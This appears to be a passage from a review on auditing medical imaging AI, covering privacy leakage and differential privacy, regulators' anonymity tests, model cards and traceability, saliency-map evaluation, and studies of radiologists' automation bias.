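Memorisation can also harm patients even when nobody attacks the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's old records shifts the model's predictions on that patient's future records, including some where the patient's health has changed. For example, a model that has memorised a patient's healthy X-ray might be slower to recognise disease in that patient's next one. A leakage audit could therefore be useful even to a hospital that considers an attack very unlikely.

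### Image generators that copy their training data

Some developers train models to generate synthetic scans that they hope to share in place of real ones. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025) tested how often such models reproduce real patients' scans. The tests identified about 37% of the patient data as memorised and about 69% of the synthetic images as copies. Larger data sets and smaller models reduced the copying, and training for too long increased it.

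These percentages depend on how similar two images must be to count as copies. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* describes the criteria in the literature as "subjective and non-standardised". Simple pixel comparisons can miss a slightly shifted copy, and general image-matching software may overlook small anatomical details. Scardace and colleagues built a tool for brain scans that recognises a copy even after changes in position, brightness or noise. Under such changes, its average F1 score was 46 percentage points higher than those of existing methods.

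*The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) found that traces left by de-identification increase the risk that models generating chest X-rays from text will memorise their training data.

### Differential privacy

Attacks can only show that a model leaks. Differential privacy works from the other direction, with a training guarantee that limits how much one patient's data can change the resulting model. Suppose data sets D and D′ are identical except that D includes one extra patient. Training involves chance, so each data set could lead to many different models. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models:

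Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits how much more likely any outcome can become when the patient joins the data. The number δ (delta) is an allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit. Developers usually make it tiny, and Ziller and colleagues used 0.0000008. If both numbers are 0, the patient makes no difference and the model learns nothing from anyone. To achieve the guarantee, developers limit how much each image can change the model at each training step and add random noise.

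The formula leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be all the models that would make an attacker answer "yes, this patient was in the data". The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate, and the one on the right is its false positive rate, so:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

| ε | Limit at a 1% false positive rate | Limit at a 0.1% false positive rate |
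|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | None of any use | None of any use |

At ε = 1, an attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate can find at most 2.7% of the training patients, whatever attack they use. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the same formula gives a meaningless limit of 2,981%. Applying the definition of differential privacy to the attacker's "not in the training data" answers lowers the limit to 99.97%, which is still too high to guarantee any useful protection.

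An auditor can also use the formula to catch a false claim. In the worst case in Askari and Golnari's table, the true positive rate was 124 times the false positive rate. The natural logarithm of 124 is 4.8, so a claim that this way of training had an ε of 3 would be false. But the lower bound an auditor finds for ε depends on the attack. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a set of auditing tools, ran two versions of LiRA on a standard set of everyday photographs. The stronger version showed that ε was at least 2.37, and the weaker one only that it was at least 1.11. If the maximum allowed ε were 2, only the stronger version would reveal the violation, so a company would have a reason to choose the weaker one.

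A buyer also has to ask whether a privacy guarantee applies to each image or each patient. Ziller and colleagues' preprint, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023), explains that they calculated the guarantee per image, so it may be much weaker for a patient with several images. In general, the ε for a patient with four images is four times the ε for one image. With ε = 1 per image, the limit at a 1% false positive rate rises from 2.7% to 55%. The public collection that Packhäuser and colleagues used averages 3.6 images per patient.

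### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Ziller and colleagues trained models at different levels of ε on three data sets: 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, and 131 CT scans of the liver. They scored the models on the first two with Matthews' correlation coefficient, where 0% is random guessing and 100% is perfect. For the liver scans, they measured how much the model's outline of the tumour overlapped with the correct one.

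| ε | Mixed scans | Skin lesions | Liver tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 15.6% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| A billion (a trillion for the mixed scans) | 70.8% | 52.0% | 29.7% |
| No differential privacy | 71.8% | 51.7% | 28.4% |

A strict privacy guarantee reduced performance fairly little on the largest data set but ruined the models trained on the small ones. Many medical data sets are small, so this is a serious obstacle.

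An ε of a billion places no meaningful limit on membership inference. Ziller and colleagues argue that it is still useful because it can prevent someone from reconstructing patients' scans, which patients are more likely to worry about. They simulated a malicious server that coordinates training across hospitals and tries to recover the images. Without differential privacy, the server recovered nearly all of them. With ε at a billion, or a trillion for the mixed scans, it recovered none, and model accuracy barely changed. At a quadrillion, it closely reconstructed 39% of the liver images. They conclude that using no differential privacy is negligent.

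Their advice is sensible where accuracy falls so little, but the comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit. The simulated server could choose the model's design and training settings, and a hospital could have detected this with a simple check. According to the preprint, when the server could not reduce the number of images in each training step to one, it recovered fewer than 5% of the mixed scans even without differential privacy.

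Small subgroups may lose more accuracy. The limit on each image's influence especially reduces what the model learns from unusual images, and a rare group has few other images that could teach it the same thing. According to the preprint, underrepresented classes often lose extra accuracy. In the liver scans at ε = 20, the model's outlines had an overlap of 79% for the liver but only 6% for the much smaller tumours.

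The evidence on whether private training treats patient groups fairly is mixed. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues gave their 2023 preprint on large-scale private training an optimistic title, *Private, fair and accurate*. Askari and Golnari, summarising other work, say that private training can either preserve fairness or erode it. Knolle and colleagues found that underrepresented groups are at higher risk from attacks, so the patients who most need protection may also lose the most accuracy. A developer who adds differential privacy should repeat the subgroup tests afterwards.

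### Failed attacks and loose guarantees

Testing a model with an attack gives a minimum for how much it leaks, since a better attack may exist, while a formal guarantee gives a maximum. The gap between the two can be so wide that neither is much help. For the skin lesion model at ε = 20, the simulated server recovered no images, while the theoretical limit for the strongest possible attacker was 22%. At ε = 1 billion, the server still recovered none, but the limit was 100%.

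A failed attack therefore doesn't show that other attacks would fail. According to the preprint, future attacks could come closer to the theoretical limit. This is a bigger problem for privacy than for accuracy, because a company can withdraw a tool that starts to miss disease but can't recall a model that other people have already downloaded.

Attack results can also overstate the privacy risk. Ziller and colleagues think membership inference has very little practical relevance, because the attacker must already have the patient's image. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), which covers models trained on health records, similarly argues that detecting membership does not by itself show a privacy risk. These objections are fair when the training data come from the general population, but weaker when everyone in the data has the same disease, because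 an employer or relative with a copy of someone's scan could then learn the diagnosis by detecting membership.

An auditable check could still require, for example, that the standard attack with 200 retrained copies finds no more than 1% of training images at a 0.1% false positive rate, and that fewer than 0.1% of patients are at high risk. Only the linear BiomedCLIP model in the table above would pass. These pass marks are invented. An outsider would need the training images and enough computing power to retrain the model, so the company would have to cooperate. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) suggests monitoring the risk without attacking the model, by checking for a large difference between its errors on new data and on the training data, which takes little computing power.

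### When does a model count as anonymous?

EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so companies have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which advises authorities on applying that law, set out a test for such claims. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and asked authorities to decide case by case.

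Under the test, the likelihood of extracting training patients' personal data directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both conditions apply to every patient, so an average over all patients is not enough. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

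The EDPB lists evidence that authorities should look for, including how the company chose its data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model withstood membership inference and reconstruction attacks. The company's documents should record who ran the tests, when, and with what results. A model that anyone can download may need more testing than one that only employees can access. If an authority cannot confirm that the protection is effective, it may conclude that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

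The opinion therefore supplies a claim, several possible measures and a consequence, but no pass mark, such as a value for ε or a limit on how many patients an attack may find. It also states that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July 2026, come closer to the technical tests. One of their methods compares what someone can infer about a person from output produced with and without that person's records. Differential privacy and LiRA are both based on a very similar comparison. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

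The draft also gives a legal reason to care about low false positive rates, because it judges an attack by whether the attacker can be confident about somebody. An attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person. But in one of the board's examples, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary and cannot tell which of the inferences is correct, so the attack does not count. The board also expects AI agents to make attacks quicker and cheaper, and recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically.

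### Why federated learning proves nothing by itself

In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own images and sends only the updated model to a central server, which combines the results. Jha, Durak and colleagues (2025) discuss the method in *Ethical framework for responsible foundational models in medical imaging*, under the heading "Federated learning: ensuring privacy". The method helps because the hospitals never have to pool their images in one place, where a single breach could expose them all.

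But the updates contain information about the images. Ziller and colleagues simulated a malicious server running federated learning, and it recovered nearly all the scans. The finished model can also memorise patients like any other model, since what it learned doesn't depend on where the images were stored. If a company offers federated learning as proof of privacy, an auditor should still ask for the attack results and any per-patient ε the company guarantees.

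## Can transparency and explanations be tested?

Transparency can mean that a company publishes information about its tool (disclosure), that a hospital can reconstruct what the tool did in a past case (traceability), or that someone can find out why the model gave a particular output (explanation). An outsider can test disclosure and traceability fairly well. Researchers have devised several tests of explanations, but an explanation can pass some of them and still be useless to a radiologist.

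### What a model card discloses

*Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* lists the nine sections of the original model card, which include intended use, training data, evaluation data, performance measures, and caveats. The FDA's draft guidance has a longer example that adds the software version, known biases, gaps in the data, and instructions for a local acceptance test. The agency does not require a card and warns companies not to treat its example as a template.

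The draft also includes a completed card for an imaginary tool that looks for "Disease X" in electrocardiograms. The card lists a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 55.3%. The PPV is that high only because 20% of the patients in the study had the disease, which the card mentions only in its description of the training data. In a hospital where 2% of patients had the disease, the PPV would be about 9%.

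The card also omits the operating point, the results for each subgroup and the pass marks the tool had to meet. The subgroup results and pass marks appear elsewhere in the FDA's example public summary, so a hospital that received only the card would not see them.

Reporting checklists do a similar job for research papers. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for reporting how researchers selected patients and predictors, built a prediction model and assessed its performance (Ning, Liu and Liu, *Advancing ethical AI in healthcare through interpretability*, 2025). CLAIM is a checklist for AI in medical imaging, and *AID-RT* proposes a model card for radiotherapy.

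An auditor can turn any of these lists into a completeness score by dividing the number of items reported by the number that apply. Suppose a list has 40 items. One company reports 38 but leaves out the operating point and the subgroup results, so it scores 95%. A second company reports both but omits eight minor items, so it scores 80%. The second company's report is more useful to a hospital. That company could also raise its score to 94% by declaring six of the missing items "not applicable". A better check would make a few items compulsory and use the score only for the rest.

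A completeness score also doesn't measure how informative an entry is. The risk entry on the FDA's example card lists "model bias" as a possible cause of wrong results, but doesn't name a group or give the size of any gap. An auditor with a checklist would still have to tick that item. The results table in the same example gives the total number of patients as 2,500, although its rows add up to 25,000, and a completeness score would not reflect that discrepancy either.

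### Whether anyone understands the document

Clinicians told the interviewers in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* that colleagues may ignore or misunderstand even essential information if its presentation is poor. They wanted it inside the software, available whenever they use the tool. Asking people whether they understand is weak evidence. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, most patients found prototype AI labels easy to understand, but that was their own rating. One study tested 27 ophthalmologists on six types of AI output and found that their actual understanding often differed from what they reported, according to Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

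The FDA's draft offers a better standard, under which companies that rely on information to control a risk should show that users can find and apply it. For the Disease X card, an auditor could show clinicians the card and ask, "In a clinic where 2% of patients have the disease, about how many of 100 flagged patients have it?" The pass mark could require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct answers to exceed 80%. If 55 of 60 clinicians answered correctly, the interval would start at about 82% and the card would pass, but the card as currently written would probably fail badly.

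Regulators disagree about whether such cards are worth requiring. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC, the US office that oversees certification of health record software, proposed dropping its model card requirement for that software. The law firm Reed Smith notes that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. That is a reasonable complaint about documents nobody reads, but a comprehension test would show whether the idea or the writing is at fault. A European interview study, *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, found that model cards were still not widely used and called for mandatory standard documentation, similar to the leaflet that comes with medicines.

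### Reconstructing one past flag

To check traceability, an auditor can pick one past case at random and ask the hospital and the company to reconstruct it. Suppose the invented hospital's triage tool flagged a chest X-ray on 3 March. The auditor asks for these records:

| Record | What the auditor needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version in use on 3 March, in a form that still runs | Nobody can repeat the result |
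| Operating point | The value in force at that moment | A score of 0.12 could mean a flag or no flag |
| Input image | The image as the model received it, after any cropping or resizing | A preparation error looks like a model error |
| Output | The score and the flag | The auditor has nothing to compare with a repeat run |
| Display | What the radiologist saw, and when | Nobody knows whether the flag arrived before the diagnosis |
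| Response | What the radiologist did next | Nobody can tell whether the flag changed anything |

The auditor then runs the old version on the stored image. If the log gives a score of 0.12 and an operating point of 0.10, the repeat run should produce the same flag and the same score, within a small tolerance for rounding. If the company has kept only its current version, and that version gives the image 0.08, the auditor can't tell whether an update changed the score or the log was wrong, so the tool fails the check.

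Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can get advance permission for certain model updates and then make them without a new application. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to plan foreseeable updates and include them in their next application. Two hospitals with the same product could therefore have different versions of the model, and the version at one hospital could change from one month to the next.

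Hospitals also have good reason to change the operating point. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. With the original operating point, one model's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked the images well, with an AUC above 0.82, so a lower operating point would have restored much of the sensitivity. A hospital that made this change without logging it could not later explain why the tool had missed one patient and flagged a similar one.

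One successful reconstruction proves little, but if an auditor picks 60 cases at random and the hospital can reconstruct all of them, the true failure rate is probably below 5%. The sample should include images that the tool refused to analyse or did not flag, because a log that covers only flagged images is no help to a patient whose disease the tool missed.

This check takes little effort and has an obvious pass mark, so it is surprising that it gets so much less attention than explanations. ONC's proposal would even remove the certification criterion for audit reports, according to Holland & Knight (2026). That criterion applies to health record software rather than imaging tools, but an auditor would look for the radiologist's response in the hospital's record system, among other places.

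### How a saliency map works

Most explanations of imaging AI are saliency maps, heat maps meant to show which parts of an image influenced the output. The most popular method, Grad-CAM, appears in 20 of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed. It uses the last layers of the network, where the model has turned the image into a stack of small grids. Each grid F_k responds to some pattern, and its values are high where the pattern occurs. To explain the score y for a disease, Grad-CAM first measures how much y would change if the values in each grid rose slightly, averaged over the grid's positions:

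α_k = average of ∂y/∂F_k

It then adds up the grids, weighted by these numbers, and sets negative values to zero:

map = max(0, Σ α_k × F_k)

Software stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it. A bright area means that patterns there pushed the score up, but the map does not show what those patterns are.

### Do the maps depend on the model?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that any saliency map should pass. The tester makes a map with the trained model, replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, and makes a new map for the same image. The tester can replace all the weights at once, replace them cumulatively layer by layer, or replace those in one layer while keeping the rest. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so if the two maps look alike, the first can't have shown what the model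 learned. A second version compares the original map with one from a model trained on shuffled labels.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that two popular explanation methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the model's weights. Arun and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on two medical imaging data sets in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. Five methods failed the test of whether their maps depended on the model's weights on one data set, and two failed it on the other. All eight failed at least one of the study's criteria.

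More recent results are mixed. Grad-CAM passed for both of Chapagai and colleagues' models, with correlations between the original and randomised maps of 0.03 and −0.13. A newer method, LeGrad, did much worse in *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*. Randomising the last block of the network changed the predicted disease for a third to two thirds of the images, but the maps barely changed, with correlations above 0.93.

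*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images and the task. For example, guided backpropagation passed on specially designed images with several objects. An auditor should therefore run the test on the kind of images the tool will read. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model, and the map can still give a misleading picture of it.

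### Do the maps stay the same when the model is retrained?

Researchers test repeatability by training the same type of model twice from different random starting points and comparing the saliency maps. Arun and colleagues found that most methods were less repeatable than networks trained specifically to locate abnormalities. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared maps from glaucoma models trained on different parts of the same data. For two of the network designs, the typical correlation between maps was between 0 and 0.25.

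Low repeatability is worrying if a hospital expects explanations to stay the same after a model update. But it does not necessarily mean the maps are wrong, because two equally accurate models may rely on different parts of the eye, and accurate maps of each would then differ. Maps score badly on the weight test if they change too little when the model changes, and on the repeatability test if they change too much. An auditor who used both tests would first need to check whether the retrained models agree with each other on individual patients.

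### Do the maps match what experts outline?

The simplest overlap test counts a hit when the brightest point of the map falls inside the area a radiologist has outlined. Saporta and colleagues (2022) found that saliency maps located findings on chest X-rays less accurately than radiologists. Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison on 520 findings in Stanford X-rays. Grad-CAM hit the outlined area 57.5% of the time with one model and 38.1% with the other, compared with 88.8% for radiologists asked to mark the most representative point. Hit rates depend heavily on the size of the target. The better model's rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the training hospital but 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi.

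Overlap is easy to turn into a check, but it measures whether the map looks right to an expert, and the model may have relied on something else. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) show this in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained a model to recognise three types of brain tumour, with and without an extra training step that rewards consistent maps. The extra step raised the hit rate from 27% to 36%. They also used three measures to test how well the maps identified the areas that affected the model's answer. One improved, one got worse and one did not change.

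For pituitary tumours, both models were right more than 94% of the time, but fewer than 13% of the maps had their brightest point on the tumour. Earlier work on the same images had shown that a model can identify the tumour type from parts of the scan outside the tumour, partly because of how researchers chose the slices. A map that misses the tumour may therefore accurately show that the model has learned a shortcut. A company required to show that its maps overlap the tumour could hide this problem by training the model to produce better-looking maps.

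### Do the maps show what the model used?

A more direct test hides parts of the image and measures how the model's output changes. If the map is faithful, hiding the areas it marks brightest should make the model's confidence drop faster than hiding areas at random. The tester removes the image piece by piece, starting with the areas brightest on the map, and averages the model's confidence across the steps, so a lower average means a better map.

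The result depends on how the tester hides the pieces. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven types of saliency map on a model that reads breast MRI scans. The table gives the average confidence for two of these map types when they painted the pieces black and when they made the model ignore them.

| Order of removal | Pieces painted black | Pieces ignored by the model |
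|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM clearly beats chance when the model ignores the removed pieces, but does no better than chance when they are painted black. This is probably because black patches make the scan unlike anything in the model's training data, so its confidence drops sharply whichever pieces the tester removes. Poolpol and colleagues recommend having the model ignore the pieces. Their model classified only 57% of scans correctly, and they tested it on a single task, so the ranking of the maps may not hold for other products. Still, the finding shows that a contract requiring a map to "beat random removal" should also specify the method of removal.

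The same hiding technique works on vision-language models that answer questions about an X-ray. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) hid up to 256 patches of a chest X-ray, one at a time, and recorded which ones affected the answer. They compared the results with the models' attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives to each patch. In three versions of the medical model MedGemma, patches with more attention tended to affect the answer slightly less, with correlations from −0.05 to −0.17. On a second data set, the correlations were close to zero. No vision-language model whose attention they could examine both used the image and had an attention map that matched the parts it used.

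Two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed the study's overlap tests, which only required beating a shuffled map. This suggests that the tests can detect a good map. However, one of the classifiers, which had the same design as Chapagai and colleagues' better model, produced maps whose brightest point hit the target only 37.5% of the time. That result would fail a test that required matching a radiologist.

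### Written explanations

Software that drafts reports can also write out its reasons, such as "the heart is enlarged because it takes up more than half the width of the chest". A fluent explanation like this is more persuasive than a heatmap but just as hard to verify, because the model may give a textbook justification that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.

Sadanandan and Behzadan studied maps rather than written reasons, but they found that LLaVA-RAD, a model built for radiology, gave the same answer with and without the image 99.1% of the time. If it wrote that it had seen an enlarged heart, that could be true of the patient but would almost never explain the answer. Training another model to answer consistently when users rephrased a question also made it rely less on the image, so consistent answers are poor evidence that a model has used the X-ray.

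An auditor could test written explanations by removing what they mention. If the model attributes a diagnosis to a shadow in the left lung, the auditor can cover the shadow and run the model again. The diagnosis should change more often than it does when the auditor covers an area of the same size elsewhere. The auditor should also run every question without the image, and with another patient's image. A product that still describes the same shadow in either case should fail.

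These tests can more easily show that an explanation is false than that it is complete. Covering the shadow may change the model's answer even if the explanation left out something else the model relied on, such as the patient's age in the referral letter.

### Should validation come before explanation?

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that hospitals should put thorough validation ahead of explanations. In their view, explanations added to a finished model offer false reassurance about individual patients. A map that highlights the base of the left lung does not show whether the model responded to pneumonia, a tube or a fold of skin. The radiologist has to guess, and will naturally assume that the model relied on the same finding a radiologist would have.

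Chapagai and colleagues' main experiment supports this view. They tested whether a map could show a radiologist that a particular flag was wrong, which is probably the most useful thing it could do. For each flag, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest rather than the edges of the image. About half to two thirds of the flags were false alarms, depending on the model and hospital, so there were many errors to find.

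At the training hospital, the better model's maps did not help distinguish correct flags from false alarms (AUC 0.48, where 0.5 is chance). The distance between the model's score and the operating point was more useful, with an AUC of 0.65. Adding the map to an error detector based on the model's confidence never improved its AUC by more than about 0.01. In Hanoi, 57% of the flags were false alarms. Keeping only the half with scores furthest above the operating point cut this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50%. The relationship between maps and errors reversed between hospitals, so a rule learned at the training hospital made error detection worse in Hanoi.

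The main reply is that explanations help developers find shortcuts that an accuracy figure would not reveal. Ning and colleagues describe a project in emergency care that searched among almost equally accurate models for a fairer one, and identified predictors that might reflect bias. The fairer model was a simple formula with a visible weight for each predictor. They accept that images may need more complex models, for which explanations provide only "some insights". Even so, if the maps for many images highlight the corner where a hospital prints its name, a developer knows what to investigate. The developer can then cover the corner and measure the change in accuracy to test whether the model relies on the name.

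Others defend explanations because patients and doctors need grounds to contest a result. Validation can't fully meet this need, since knowing that a tool's sensitivity is 95% doesn't help a patient whose cancer it missed. But a saliency map wouldn't help that patient much either. The traceability records and a second radiologist's reading of the image would give much better grounds for a complaint.

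Ghassemi and colleagues are probably right about the decision to approve or buy a tool, because a well-validated tool with no explanation is safer than a poorly validated one with convincing saliency maps. Developers should still use these maps to look for faults, and auditors should ask developers what they found.

### Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 23 of the 34 studies that directly measured clinicians' decisions reported an improvement, but that count includes gains that came from the AI itself rather than from its explanations. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without the AI, 87.7% with its prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The review cites the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among its positive results, although the map added only 0.8 points, which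 was not statistically significant.

The other strong studies also give little support for maps. When researchers installed a tool with Grad-CAM maps in a working emergency department, the 45 doctors did not change their diagnoses. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate. Explanations that show similar past cases or name a recognisable feature may work better than maps. In one study, example cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. But most of the evidence is weak. The median study had ten clinicians, and only eight studies had a low risk of bias.

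Explanations have the worst results when the AI is wrong, which is when they would matter most. Only six studies directly tested explanations in this situation, and two of them found a benefit. In one of the others, clinicians accepted 86% of the mistakes that researchers had deliberately put into the AI's output, an example of the wider problem of over-reliance on AI. A broader review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that explanations often raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in unreliable ones, but occasionally had the opposite effect.

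A company that claims its explanations help doctors should have to run a reader study in which doctors read images without AI, with the AI's output alone, and with the output plus the explanation. The main comparison is between the last two conditions, with separate results for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong. A reasonable pass mark would require the explanation to help doctors reject wrong outputs without making them reject many more correct ones.

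## Can human oversight be tested?

Researchers can test human oversight by showing clinicians incorrect AI outputs and counting how many they correct. Hospitals can run a version of this test in daily practice, though it takes more work than checking signatures.

Human oversight requirements often state that a clinician must review every output. An auditor can check the signatures to confirm that somebody approved each report. But the rule protects patients only if the clinician examines the image and corrects the output when it is wrong, and signatures do not show whether this happened. The EU AI Act requires designs that help users resist over-reliance, but such a design is not evidence that users do resist it.

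### Accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones

Automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system. A radiologist might call a mammogram normal because the tool found nothing, or recall a healthy woman because the tool flagged her. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies call the opposite fault, rejecting a correct output, algorithmic aversion. A test has to measure both, because one that counted only the errors clinicians accept would give a perfect score to a radiologist who always contradicted the tool.

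In a reader study, researchers can replace some of the tool's outputs with wrong ones, or pick cases that the tool really got wrong. The readers don't know which cases these are. Two rates then describe their behaviour:

correction rate = wrong outputs the reader corrects / all wrong outputs

overturn rate = right outputs the reader changes / all right outputs

Suppose four radiologists read the same 200 X-rays with a tool that gives a yes-or-no answer and is right on 180 of them.

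| Reader | Wrong outputs corrected (of 20) | Right outputs overturned (of 180) | All outputs changed | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 16 (80%) | 9 (5%) | 25 (12.5%) | 93.5% |
| Passive | 2 (10%) | 0 (0%) | 2 (1%) | 91% |
| Distrustful | 18 (90%) | 54 (30%) | 72 (36%) | 72% |
| Erratic | 2 (10%) | 23 (13%) | 25 (12.5%) | 79.5% |

The careful and erratic readers changed the same number of outputs, so the override rate (the share of outputs changed) can't be used to distinguish them. The careful and passive readers have nearly the same overall accuracy because the tool makes so few mistakes.

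If a is the share of outputs that are right, c the correction rate and o the overturn rate, then:

final accuracy = a × (1 − o) + (1 − a) × c

A radiologist using the tool is more accurate than the tool alone only if (1 − a) × c is greater than a × o, where a is the tool's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the radiologist corrects, and o is the share of its right answers that the radiologist overturns. If the tool is right 90% of the time, the correction rate has to be more than nine times the overturn rate. If it is right 99% of the time, a radiologist who corrects 80% of its errors makes the results less accurate by overturning more than about 0.8% of its right answers. A missed cancer and a false alarm lower accuracy equally, so an auditor should also report the two rates separately for each kind of error.

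The same readers also need to read the same cases without AI. If they find only 60% of the tumours on their own, a correction rate of 60% means that the tumours are hard to see, and is not evidence that the readers lack vigilance.

### What happened when the AI was wrong

The best-known experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

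In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how readers respond to real mistakes made by a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancer cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the 14 healthy cases that it wrongly flagged, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, whereas automation bias would have lowered it.

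One possible reason is that the software marks any area scoring at least 10 out of 100, so a low score may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI's highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with it. Everyone read the cases without AI first, so seeing them again may also explain part of both changes.

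A drop like this doesn't prove that a tool does more harm than good. Suppose a tool finds 90% of cancers, and readers find 80% of those cancers without its help and 95% with it. Suppose they also find 71% of the cancers the tool misses when reading without it, but only 39% when reading with it. Their total sensitivity would still rise from 79% to 89%. A hospital could reasonably accept that trade-off, but it should be aware of it.

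There is only weak evidence so far for a popular safeguard, having radiologists form their own opinion before they see the AI's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which researchers shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category. Six radiologists followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it first, and in 61 of 180 when they saw it after their own reading. Heat maps roughly halved both figures, but every reader saw the maps in the final round, so the order may have affected the result. Most studies of explanations have found less benefit. Some of the errors would probably have happened anyway, since the same radiologists were wrong on about 14% of the unaltered cases when reading alone.

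Clinicians may also act on an output they don't believe. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) showed nine radiologists brain scans, half of which had at least one false AI finding. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked arteries as certainly clear 19 times out of 30 without AI and 7 times with it, while very experienced readers did so 19 times either way. But two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a positive AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. It therefore makes sense to score the diagnosis and the recommended next step separately, as *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* did with radiology residents.

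Not every study finds that radiologists trust AI too much. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review first readings by either an AI or another radiologist. Across both kinds, they corrected 213 of 446 wrong readings (48%) and overturned 68 of 1,314 correct ones (5%). The odds that they corrected a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Telling them that a reading came from the AI raised the share of AI readings in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. But they also dismissed 13 correct cancer findings, all from the AI. The radiologists had read a summary of the AI's common failures beforehand, which may have made them more sceptical than usual.

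### Reviewing a drafted report

When AI drafts the whole report, the radiologist has to notice false sentences and omissions, which are harder to spot. How often these errors occur depends on the product. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* reported invented findings in 0.3% of one model's reports and 17.4% of another's.

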